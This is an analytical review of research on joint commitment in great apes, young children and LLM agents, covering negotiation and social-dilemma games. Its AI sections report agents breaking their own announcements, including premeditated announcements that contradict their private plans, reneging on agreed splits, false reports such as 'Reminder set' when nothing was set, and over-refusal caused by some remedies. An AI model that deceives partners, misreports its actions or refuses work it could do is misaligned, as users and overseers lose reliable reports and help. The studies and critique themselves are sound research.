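Research on joint commitment in apes had mostly looked for signs of obligation, such as reluctance to leave a partner. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, call the obligation that partners feel once they are committed "joint commitment as a product". They studied joint commitment as a process, the exchange of signals through which partners enter and later leave a shared activity. They argue that the process must come first, since partners have to establish a commitment before they can feel bound by it.

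Researchers analysed 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive bonobos and chimpanzees. They defined an entry phase as mutual gaze and signals before the activity began. In one video, a male bonobo called Kelele approaches another, Diwani, and they look at each other. Diwani stretches out a leg and offers an arm twice. Kelele jerks his head, Diwani offers the arm again, and Kelele starts grooming it, almost 40 seconds after their eyes first met. In another video, a chimpanzee called Roy walks up to Conan, sits down and starts grooming him without looking at him.

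| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with an entry phase | 90% of 410 | 69% of 805 |
| Average length of entry | 12.7 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Interactions with an exit phase | 92% of 397 | 86% of 798 |
| Average length of exit | 16.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Exits in which partners exchanged looks or signals | 51% of 324 | 39% of 659 |

The exit rates are high partly because the definition was broad. If an ape glanced at its partner before walking off, that counted as an exit phase, even if the partner never returned the look. These one-sided exits made up 29% of the bonobos' exits and 39% of the chimpanzees'. The last row is therefore better evidence that the partners ended the activity together. Mutual exits were more common after play (60%) than after grooming (35%). Heesen and colleagues had predicted this because play is fast and rough, and both partners act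 at once. Another reason may be that apes often groom a partner who is facing away.

Bonobos had shorter entries and exits with partners they were close to, much as people skip formalities with friends. Chimpanzees showed no such clear pattern, and differences in rank had no clear effect in either species. The researchers think a more likely explanation than politeness is that apes are more alert around partners they don't know well.

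The study shows that apes often check with each other before they start and before they stop. It can't show that either partner feels obliged to the other, because an ape has good reason to find out whether another wants to play even if there is no obligation between them. The results still count against Tomasello's theory if it is read broadly. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of evidence against the theory, quotes its claim that chimpanzees communicate little or not at all about their collaboration. But the theory is chiefly about group hunting, and captive apes with regular meals have more time than wild ones to check with each other first.

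### Agents that agree and then act differently

Two LLM agents can't exchange a look, but common knowledge should be easier for them in one respect. The software can give both a complete transcript and inform each that the other sees its messages. They still have to agree on a plan and carry it out. *When Plans Collide*, a study from 2026, uses Bratman's theory to divide this into three stages:

1. Mutual responsiveness: the agents find out what they need to know about each other.
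2. Joint plan formation: they commit to one shared plan, not to two separate ones.
3. Subplan execution: each agent's actions fit the shared plan, right up to the final decision.

Bratman holds that responsiveness continues throughout a joint activity, so the first stage covers only part of what he means by it. The study found problems at every stage. Agents disclosed too little, then fixed on proposals they had made without the necessary information, and finally abandoned plans they had agreed to.

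*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives detailed results for a game of this kind. Two agents share a pool of, for example, 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has three private projects, such as one that needs 1 stone and 5 wood and is worth 9 points. Each can send up to five messages before both request materials at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the pool for any material, both get nothing. They need at least three messages to be sure of a good split: one agent describes its projects, the other proposes a division, and the first checks and accepts it.

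The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only problems that each model could solve alone with full information. Pairs of the same model did much better when they could talk. When their interests conflicted most, they earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward with talking and 18.0% without. When their interests were fully compatible, they earned 87.2% with talking and 56.8% without. Even then, the pairs that talked found the best joint result in only 70.2% of rounds.

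Giving the agents the information they lacked solved only part of the problem. In 120 further games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, both agents saw all the projects at the start. Rounds in which they had incompatible ideas of the situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, and their share of the best possible reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3%. But they found the best joint result no more often than before, and when a pair had settled on a workable but suboptimal split, they were twice as likely to repeat it in the next round.

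At the second stage, agents explicitly proposed what their partner should take in only 12.9% of rounds, usually in the first message, before either knew what the other needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of these proposals and GPT-5 mini 21%. Agents can also exchange proposals without accepting any. In an example from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a buyer offers to change the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responds by offering accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000, without accepting or rejecting the buyer's offer. Each offer makes sense by itself, but the buyer and seller have agreed on nothing.

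The third stage can fail even after an explicit agreement. In one game that Yao and colleagues describe, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and asked for exactly that share. The proposer then worked out that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and asked for all 10. Their requests totaled 12 wood from a pool of 10, so both got nothing.

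Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". The agent's private reasoning mentions the stone its partner would take "as discussed" but not its own offer to take only 8 wood, so it may have forgotten that offer. But its instructions were to maximise its own reward, and they included a sample of private reasoning that read "I should bluff," so it could also have been gambling that its partner would leave some wood unbought. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated such breakdowns from rational defection.

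An LLM that judged the transcripts found that an agent had gone back on what it said in 17.1% of rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds in which both agents got nothing. Under the definition used, even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" could count as a commitment, and the partner did not have to have accepted anything, so these are not rates of broken joint commitments. The judge also found that the agents had agreed on how to divide the resources and then kept to the division in 25.8% of rounds, and in 43.9% of the rounds with the best joint result. These agents could complete all three stages, but not reliably. The study included no flagship models and no pairs of people, so it doesn't show whether stronger models do better or how people would have fared.

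### Promises that an agent cannot carry out

A proposal and an acceptance may also fail because one party won't be able to do its part. Searle counted a promise as defective if the speaker can't do what they promise, and an AI agent's commitment is defective in the same way if the agent can't carry it out.

Tang and colleagues test whether an agent's promise is feasible or empty using only the agent's message and its set-up. A promise is feasible if the agent's tools, and whatever can make it run again, provide some way for the promised action to happen at the right time. Otherwise it is empty. The agent may lack any means of doing the thing, as when it promises an email without an email tool. It may not be running when the time comes. Or the promise may depend on a third party, such as a colleague who will call back, when the agent has no way to pass on the request. A feasible promise can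 still go unkept if the agent doesn't call the tool it needs before its turn ends.

When we apply the test to "I'll remind you tomorrow", we first find that the agent itself has to act. It must act at a set time, not when the user next writes, so something has to start it tomorrow or send the reminder for it. Whether this is possible depends on which of the study's five set-ups the agent has. The last column gives the failure rate of the four small open-weight models across all 293 requests when they hadn't been told when they would run.

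| Set-up | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Empty, because nothing will start the agent tomorrow | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | Empty, for the same reason | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | Feasible, if the agent sets the reminder in this turn | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a lasting memory | Empty, because the agent can store the request but won't be running to act on it | 28.8% |
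| Basic tools and tickets to a human team | Empty as worded, though the agent could ask the team to send a reminder | 23.7% |

In the scheduler set-up, Tang and colleagues checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, so an agent that set the reminder for the wrong day would have passed.

The 45.9% failure rate consists of 37.2% empty promises and 8.7% false reports, such as "Reminder set" when the agent had set nothing. The LLM that graded the replies was stricter than the human annotators, but the researchers calculate that the rate would still be at least 31.5% if they excluded every failure of the kind that the annotators disputed. The rate also depends on the mix of requests, and was 26.2% for those adapted from commands to voice assistants. GPT-6.1 Sol failed much less often, mainly because in 81.6% of its replies with no tools, it told the user plainly that it couldn't do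 what they asked. However, it was also the LLM that graded the replies, including its own.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models: a few factual sentences about when the agent runs, instructions to call the right tool or else decline, and a program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones. A remedy can cause what the researchers call over-refusal, where an agent turns down requests it could have met. An agent with no tools can't over-refuse, because it can't meet any of the requests. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

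| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about when the agent runs | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting replies | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best here, though it raised over-refusal by 5 points with a memory tool. It also changes only what the agent tells the user, so if an agent promises a reminder without setting one, the program removes the promise but does not set the reminder.

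## Doing one's part when it costs something

An agent that can keep a promise may still have a reason to break it. For example, one of the carriers might get a call from a friend with a better offer when they are halfway up the stairs. If that carrier would rather finish the job anyway, staying is not evidence of commitment. Experimenters therefore look for cases in which a player loses more than they gain by doing their part. In some of these cases the players have announced what they will do, and in others they have only agreed to play and started playing.

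### Announcements the models never made

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told language models that they had announced something and then let them choose what to do. They tested nine models from six developers in six games. One was the Diner's Dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap dish gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders the expensive one, each ends up with 10 − 8 = 2. But in a group of five, a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more units of enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, for a net gain of 3.8 whatever the others order.

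In each trial, the model read the rules, a line stating what it had publicly announced, and a count of what the other players had announced. It then chose privately, and the game ended. No other agents took part. The researchers tested every combination of announcements that could make a difference in groups of three, four and five. They asked each model five times per combination and used its most common answer.

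On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, a small model, did so least often (29.4%), and Google's Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2%). The rate hardly varied with group size.

Some of these departures helped the other players. In the game Tragedy of the Commons, each player catches up to five fish, and if the group takes more than three per player, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. A player who announces five and takes two may save the lake for everyone. Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by who gained from them, assuming that the other players did as they had announced.

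| Type of departure | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | How often models made it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

The models were much more willing to take a gain when doing so didn't hurt the group. Some of the apparent sabotage may have been gambling. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses 5 unless at least one player volunteers, and a volunteer gives up the 1 that the others get. A player who announces that it will volunteer and then doesn't may be counting on someone else to do it.

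Probably none of these departures broke a promise. People make promises voluntarily, and these models had not announced anything. Someone who found a note in their pocket saying they had promised to carry a stranger's table would probably not feel bound by it. However, an LLM's only access to what it said earlier is the text in its context, so it cannot tell a false record from a true one. The experiment can therefore measure how much a record of a model's own announcement affects its choice. Even a true record would have shown only an announcement that no one had accepted. The prompt also told the model to "maximize your outcome", so a model that accepted a worse outcome to keep its word would have been disobeying its instructions.

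GPT-5, an OpenAI model, seems to have ignored the record. In the Diner's Dilemma, it departed from its announcement in 50% of cases. A player who always ordered the expensive dish would have the same rate, because half of the assigned announcements were "cheap". In the Public Goods game, players choose how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pool, and a player always does best by keeping all five. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of cases, the rate we would expect from a player who always gave nothing, since five of the six possible announcements were to give at least one token.

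In a third game, Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort by any player, and extra effort is wasted. GPT-5 departed in 83% of cases here too, and all of these departures were win-win. Matching the lowest effort the others had announced would produce this result, so GPT-5 apparently relied on the other players' announcements while ignoring its own.

Qwen3-30B, by contrast, always contributed the recorded amount in the Public Goods game, although every token it gave lowered its own payoff. But it also stuck to the record in at least 94% of cases in Weakest Link, where it could usually have done better for itself without harming anyone, so it may simply have been repeating the number in the prompt.

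Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations of 20,428 departures. The scale ran from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning about whether anyone would notice the departure. For most models, most departures scored low, which the researchers describe as unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deception. However, the explanations were brief, so a model could have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

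The researchers argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from its own. This doesn't follow, because a model that chooses its own announcement can choose one it is willing to keep.

### Announcements the agents made themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. The agents announced their choices one at a time, and each saw the earlier announcements before making its own. After each round they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the software included these ratings in the next round's planning prompt. The table gives the share of announcements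 that the agents broke when all five used the same model.

| Game | What makes it difficult | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | The expensive dish is better for the diner and worse for the table | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is worth it only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the group catches too much | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
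| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must volunteer, but each would rather not | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Contributions help the group and cost the giver | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Effort pays only if everyone makes it | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

These percentages don't measure bad faith. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama have almost the same score, but the GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, earning 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning an average of 2.99 out of the 3 that full cooperation would bring.

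Nobody at a real table would complain if a friend threatened to order lobster and then had a salad. If the friend owed the others anything, it was restraint, and they would gladly waive any right to have the friend order the lobster. Llama's 98.4% therefore reflects cooperation that its announcements misdescribed. The study doesn't explain why the agents announced the opposite of what they did. They also gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, close to the bottom of the scale, even though they cooperated in nearly every round.

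Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is also less impressive than it looks, because the game doesn't show whether Claude would keep a promise that had become inconvenient. Each player earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. If the other four choose an effort of 5, a player who matches them earns 15 − 10 = 5, and one who chooses 4 earns 12 − 8 = 4, so breaking the promise would have reduced Claude's earnings. The game is a stag hunt, and the agents' announcements gave each other the assurance they needed. That assurance was worth having, since GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.62 a round with the same opportunity to talk.

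#### Honesty over ten rounds

Some agents became more honest over time. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. It had stopped announcing the cheap dish but kept ordering the expensive one, and its average payoff stayed at about 2, the amount players get when everyone orders the expensive dish.

The Public Goods game shows more clearly that honesty and cooperation don't always go together. Each of five agents starts with five tokens and can contribute to a shared pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.3 to every agent, and its contributor loses a net 0.7. If the agents contribute *c* tokens on average, their average payoff is 5 − *c* + 1.5*c*, or 5 + 0.5*c*. We can therefore work out their average contribution from their average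 payoff.

| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Announcements broken, last round | Average contribution, first round | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 tokens | 0.1 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0 tokens | 2.1 tokens |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 tokens | 0.4 tokens |

GPT-5.2 and Claude both became honest about their contributions, Claude mostly by the second round and GPT-5.2 over about five. Each ended up contributing what it said it would, which was almost nothing for GPT-5.2 and about two tokens for Claude. Claude's contributions are the study's best evidence of agents keeping their word at a cost, since each token lost it 0.7 in that round.

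Contributing over repeated rounds is weaker evidence of commitment, because the agents would meet again and could see who had kept their word. An agent that cared only about its own total might contribute to keep the others contributing. The prompts didn't include the number of rounds, so the agents knew of no final round in which this motive would disappear. An experimenter could test this explanation by announcing the last round in advance and seeing whether the contributions stopped.

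GPT-5.2 became less reliable in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on. The other two models did badly from the start. Every Claude and Llama agent got −5 in the first round, which means no one in any of their groups volunteered. Since 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements in that round, nearly all of them must have said they would volunteer. Each may have been counting on another agent to do it.

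#### What the private plans add

Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if it differed from the private plan the agent wrote before speaking. In the Diner's Dilemma, at least 98% of each model's broken announcements were premeditated, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's were. An agent that planned to volunteer, said so, and then heard someone else offer might well decide that the group no longer needed its help.

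If five agents announce the cheap dish while each plans to order the expensive one, they never share an intention in Bratman's sense. On Gilbert's account they may still be jointly committed, as Marta and José are, because they have openly expressed to each other their readiness to commit. One could object that players express no such readiness when they all know that anyone can announce anything and no one can enforce it. An agent that means what it announces and later changes its mind more clearly fails to do its part.

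The plans are text that the models generated when prompted, not a direct view of what the models were doing. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. When it was time to act, the software showed the agent its plan again and told it that its choice was private. An agent that simply followed its notes would look as if it had carried out a premeditated deception.

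### Groups that mix models

When Shi and colleagues had Claude and GPT-5.2 agents play the Diner's Dilemma together, all the agents ordered the expensive dish, so none took advantage of the others. In the first round about nine in ten announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth they all truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 over those rounds as they learned to rely on each other to defect.

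Llama did worse in mixed company. The payoffs below are for groups in which the odd one out announced first.

| One agent | Four others | Payoff of the one | Average payoff of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |

The researchers explain this by saying that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. When the others announce the cheap dish, Llama orders it and then has to pay a share of the large bill they run up. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which suggests that it trusted their announcements.

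But the payoffs only partly fit this explanation. If four Claude agents always order the expensive dish, a Llama agent gets 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering the cheap one. Llama's average of 0.02 would then mean that it ordered the cheap dish in about 52% of rounds, which would also produce Claude's average of 2.62. Yet the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements in these groups, so most of the time they announced the expensive dish and then ordered it. Llama therefore often ordered the cheap dish even when the Claude agents had truthfully announced the expensive one.

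Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish. In all-Llama groups, every agent heard the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway. An older model, Llama 3.3, behaved similarly in the experiment with assigned announcements, ordering the cheap dish whenever the prompt told it that it had announced the expensive one. Neither explanation accounts for the groups with two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, in which Llama came out ahead, 4.38 to 1.53.

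Llama didn't treat its own announcements as binding either. When it was alone among GPT-5.2 or Claude agents, it broke about half of them if it spoke first and more if it spoke last. In a joint commitment, each party must be able to rely on the other's word and must keep its own. Even on the researchers' explanation, Llama relied on the other agents' word but didn't keep its own. Contracts that penalise broken announcements could change how the agents behave, but only by making defection less rewarding.

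### What children do after agreeing to play

People who agree to do something together rarely say what each will owe the other if things go wrong. The carriers say "Shall we?" and "Yes" without mentioning that one will wait on the landing while the other ties a shoelace. *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) examines whether young children recognise such unstated duties by comparing children who played with a partner and children who played next to one.

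In the first study, 36 children aged about three and a half each met a large puppet controlled by an adult. With half of the children, the puppet asked "Will you play with me?", waited for a yes or a nod, and then took turns with the child on the same puzzle. After each round, the puppet said "We did a good job!" With the other half, the puppet worked on its own identical puzzle and said "I did a good job!" Both groups then went through the same five mishaps. A second study repeated three of the mishaps with 36 other children, this time with the puppet across the room when the adult questioned the child or asked them to share out stickers.

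| What the child did | Played together | Played side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for the puppet or helped when it stopped to fix its cap | 67% | 20% |
| Began repairing the puzzle the puppet had knocked over before the adult noticed | 44% | 0% |
| Tidied up all the blocks when the puppet wouldn't do its share (both studies) | 86% | 58% |
| Didn't tell the adult that the puppet had cheated (both studies) | 72% | 67% |
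| Gave the puppet about half of the stickers or more (both studies) | 69% | 56% |

The groups differed reliably in the first three rows but not in the last two. The tidying result comes closest to testing whether children do their part when it is a burden. The puppet put one of the fourteen blocks away, dropped the next, said "Oh no, that's no fun!" and stopped working, which left the child with thirteen. The adult had said that the rewards would come only after the tidying, so both groups had a selfish reason to finish. That reason can't explain why more of the children who had played together did the puppet's share as well as their own.

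The repair result is harder to interpret because children who had been playing with the puppet saw their own puzzle fall apart, while those who had been playing next to it saw only the puppet's puzzle fall apart. The first group therefore had more reason to hurry, as Gräfenhain and colleagues acknowledge. They also noticed that in this group, none of the ten children who helped with the repair blamed the puppet when the adult asked what had happened. Their silence looks like loyalty, though most children in both groups kept quiet about the cheating, perhaps because they had benefited from it too.

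A stricter test removes the child's own stake in finishing. Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children’s Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, had 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half work in pairs on an apparatus that gave one child in each pair her reward early. Her partner could get a reward only if the first child kept working, though the first child would gain nothing more. The older children eagerly carried on until their partner had been rewarded, but the younger ones did not. A second experiment confirmed that the younger children understood the task, so confusion doesn't explain why they stopped.

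The older children helped less readily in a control condition, where they had not been collaborating with the partner, so kindness to someone who was missing out does not fully explain their help. Working together added something, which could be an obligation, as Gilbert would say, or the intention that both partners get their rewards, which Bratman would expect to last until both had them.

*Collaboration in Young Children* (Tomasello and Hamann, 2011) presents research of this kind as evidence that children have skills and motives for collaboration that no other species has. Such a comparison needs the control condition, because an ape that helps another to reach food may be generally helpful, or may like pulling on things. Its behaviour would resemble that of the older children only if it helped more after working with that partner.

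### The sense of commitment

Children who agreed to play with the puppet also played three rounds with it, so either the agreement or the playing could have made them wait. The philosopher John Michael and the psychologists Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich propose that a person can feel committed without an agreement, simply because they see that someone else has a goal, needs their contribution to reach it and is counting on getting it. On their account, this sense of commitment can be stronger or weaker.

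A partner's effort should strengthen a person's sense of commitment. If two people are moving furniture and one has spent an hour taking the door off its hinges, the other will find it harder to go home than if they had both just arrived. A partner's reliance should have the same effect, for instance when the first person has turned down other help. Repetition should too, because two people who have moved furniture together every Saturday for a year come to expect each other to turn up, even if neither ever promised to.

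The puzzle game had all of these to some extent. The puppet took its turns, needed the child's help to raise the chute, and had raised it with the child several times before anything went wrong. The children who had played alongside the puppet had seen it work just as hard, but on something that didn't need them. A child could therefore have waited out of a sense of commitment, without thinking that saying "yes" had given the puppet a right to expect the child to wait. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary agreement independently of joint play, so that some children agree but have not yet played, while others play together without having agreed.

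In the reward experiment, the older children helped the unlucky child more after the two had worked together. The unlucky child also needed help in the control condition, where the two had not collaborated, so need alone doesn't explain the difference. Shared effort or a joint commitment might explain it.

The distinction matters when deciding whether to rely on a partner. A feeling that grows with effort and familiarity may be weak at the start of a project, when neither side has done much and an agreement would be most useful. It may also last too long, as when someone stays in a hopeless venture because their partner has worked so hard. An obligation of Gilbert's kind applies in full from the start and doesn't grow or fade.

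### Agents that give way without responding to each other

LLM agents can also adjust to a partner without being told to. Okada and colleagues had them forage near a predator. An agent chose one of nine locations. Those further out offered larger rewards but a greater risk of capture, and capture meant losing a fixed amount. The agent had to learn the risk from experience. After 120 trials alone, it did 60 with a partner. Each agent predicted where its partner would go and then chose a location, and the pair foraged at the midpoint between their choices. They split the rewards and losses equally.

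The researchers tested 400 pairs of agents, all running Llama 3.3, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. Prompts made some of the agents cautious, some neutral and some bold. Partners moved towards each other in both populations, but the cautious partner moved further among the agents, while the bold partner moved further among people.

To see how partners influenced each other from trial to trial, the researchers estimated how much a player's next move depended on the distance between the two players and on the partner's latest move.

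| Influence on a player's next move | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the partner | −0.371 | −0.076 |
| The partner's latest move | −0.147 | −0.016 |

The negative numbers in the first row mean that players tended to close the gap. Those in the second mean that players tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them. People did both. Agents closed the gap only weakly, and their response to the partner's latest move was too small to distinguish from zero. In another model of the choices, the estimated weight players gave to their partner's results averaged 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of the agents gave those results zero or negative weight.

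Self-interest could explain much of the agents' movement. Working alone, agents with a cautious prompt earned 7.70 per trial, and those with a bold prompt earned 14.68. A cautious agent whose partner drew it further out would have found better rewards there, which gave it a self-interested reason to become bolder. This fits the finding that the cautious agents moved further. Okada and colleagues also suggest that the personality prompts may have made the agents more rigid than people, and they tested only one model, from 2024.

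After each trial, the players divided the credit or blame. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents on a scale from 0 to 1. People who gave more weight to their partner's results were less self-serving in this way. Among agents, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners. An agent that accepts its share of the blame therefore may not give way, which is a reason for caution about the apologies that agents write.

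The foraging task measures influence rather than obligation, because the partners hadn't agreed on where to forage, neither could abandon the other, and neither had grounds for complaint if the other stayed put. A direct test of unstated obligation would be more like the puzzle game. Some pairs of agents would agree to work on a task together, and others would work on separate tasks. One agent would then stall when helping it would use up time or budget that the other needed for something better rewarded. The instructions would mention neither helping nor maximising a score. Developers train many models to help whoever asks, so an agent might help in both cases. The evidence of obligation would be how much more it helped a partner it had agreed to work with.

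## Resuming an interrupted activity: children, apes and AI agents

If two people are carrying a table upstairs and one puts down their end for no obvious reason, the other can give up, wait, try to drag the table up alone, or say "Come on, lift!" Psychologists create situations like this to look for joint commitment in toddlers and apes, because trying to bring a partner back is one of the few markers of it that don't depend on language.

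### The interruption test

The experimenter plays a game with the subject until the subject knows what each player does. Then the experimenter stops without explanation, usually for 15 or 30 seconds, and ignores whatever the subject does. Researchers later note from the video whether the subject left, waited, carried on alone or tried to bring the experimenter back.

When a partner stops taking part, a subject who wants only the result should look for another way to get it. A subject who sees the partner as a useful tool should try to get the partner working again, perhaps by pushing the partner's hand towards a handle. A subject who sees the activity as shared should also try to bring the partner back, but not just because the task needs two people. If the task does need two, these last two subjects may behave the same way, so to tell them apart an experimenter needs a task that the subject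 could also do alone.

*Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) reports the best-known version of the test. The researchers tested 32 German-speaking children, half aged 18 months and half 24 months, on four tasks that each needed two people. In one, a player pushed up a cylinder and held it there while the other reached in for a toy. In another, the players pulled a long tube apart from both ends. The other two were games without a prize, such as making a wooden block bounce on a small trampoline. The adult partner stopped playing for 15 seconds in two of the four rounds of each task.

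Three young human-raised chimpanzees did very similar tasks with a caretaker they knew well. They worked for food because toys didn't interest them. The table shows what subjects did for most of each interruption, averaged over the subjects in each group.

| During the interruption | 18-month-olds | 24-month-olds | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, or played with the apparatus in some other way | 23% | 17% | 33% |
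| Tried to do it alone | 29% | 22% | 54% |
| Waited in position | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Tried to bring the partner back | 22% | 38% | 0% |

Every child communicated with the adult about the task during at least one interruption. They pointed at the cylinder, pushed the tube towards the adult, or said things like "Man!" and "Lift it". The chimpanzees never did anything like this, although in other studies the same three had handed people containers they couldn't open themselves.

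The difference between the species is striking, but it rests on 22 interruptions of three chimpanzees, none much older than four. The researchers couldn't code the chimpanzees' glances reliably, so they may have missed subtle signals. The younger children also tried to do the task alone slightly more often than they tried to bring the adult back.

Warneken and colleagues admit that the children may have seen the adult as a tool that had stopped working. They reply that 30 of the 32 children, having got a toy out, tried at least once to put it back in, as if they wanted to keep playing and not just to have the toy. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) describes a later experiment by Warneken and others that provides better evidence. In that experiment, children tried to bring back a partner who had stopped even when they could have played the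 game in much the same way alone.

So the children probably wanted the adult's company as well as help, but they may not have thought the adult owed them either. In 2009, Gräfenhain and others compared children playing a game with an adult to children playing beside one. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring the adult back if they had been playing together, and this difference was smaller among two-year-olds. A two-year-old who shouts "Lift it!" may therefore share a goal with the adult without any idea of obligation.

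### Interrupting apes

The chimpanzees had to deal with a human partner and a strange apparatus. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2020), in *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, avoided both by interrupting bonobos that were already grooming each other. Fifteen bonobos at a French zoo took part. In some trials a keeper called one of the pair by name and gave it a snack, which left its partner waiting. In others the keeper quickly opened and shut a sliding door, making a noise that usually means the evening meal and brings the whole group over. As a control, the researchers also recorded what bonobos did when the same events interrupted them grooming themselves or playing alone.

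After the keeper's call, pairs resumed grooming 80% of the time, and lone bonobos resumed what they had been doing 50% of the time. After the door noise, the rates were 83% and 66%. These figures come from 85 interruptions of pairs but only 26 of lone bonobos. The pairs that resumed did so after 87 seconds on average, nearly always at the same spot. They almost never groomed or played with another bonobo in between, though they went back to grooming the same part of the body only 40% of the time.

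Heesen and colleagues found that the bonobo doing the grooming was more likely to restart it than the one being groomed, which suggests that bonobos don't resume simply because they like being groomed. The bonobos were also about as likely to abandon solitary play as self-grooming, so they didn't abandon self-grooming just because it is dull.

A simpler explanation is that either bonobo in a pair can restart the activity, while a lone bonobo can rely only on itself. If each partner independently had a 50% chance of going back, at least one would do so 75% of the time. If the other partner were then willing to join in, pairs would resume at close to the observed rate. A fairer control would measure how often each individual is the first to go back.

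The bonobos' signals are more suggestive. In the study described earlier, Heesen and colleagues found that bonobos and chimpanzees often exchange looks and gestures when they enter or leave an activity. In the grooming experiment, bonobos signalled more on resuming if they had broken off the grooming themselves, and more after the snack than after the door noise. This is what we would expect if a bonobo knew that it had kept its partner waiting. However, they signalled less when *leaving* for the snack than when leaving for the door, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

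#### Interruptions that nobody planned

For *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (2021), Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues then watched 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees at four zoos for about 1,300 hours. They analysed 1,180 bouts of grooming and play, and focused on 1,052 interruptions caused by something outside the pair, such as a noise, a visitor or another ape jumping over them. On average, partners resumed 71% of the time, and bonobos did so only slightly more often than chimpanzees. When they resumed, they usually went back to the same kind of play or to grooming the same part of the body.

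This seems to contradict the earlier finding that chimpanzees don't resume with a partner. But an interruption only had to last a little over three seconds, with at least one partner looking away, and in most cases the partners stayed where they were. An ape that glances at an aeroplane and then continues grooming its partner has done little to re-engage it. The resumption rate was 86% after noises and other events in the surroundings, but only 28% when food appeared.

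The researchers had expected apes to resume more often with partners they weren't close to or who differed from them in rank, as people take more care to be polite in such cases. They found neither effect. The study also had no control condition with solitary activities, so it can't separate an interest in the partner from a habit of finishing things.

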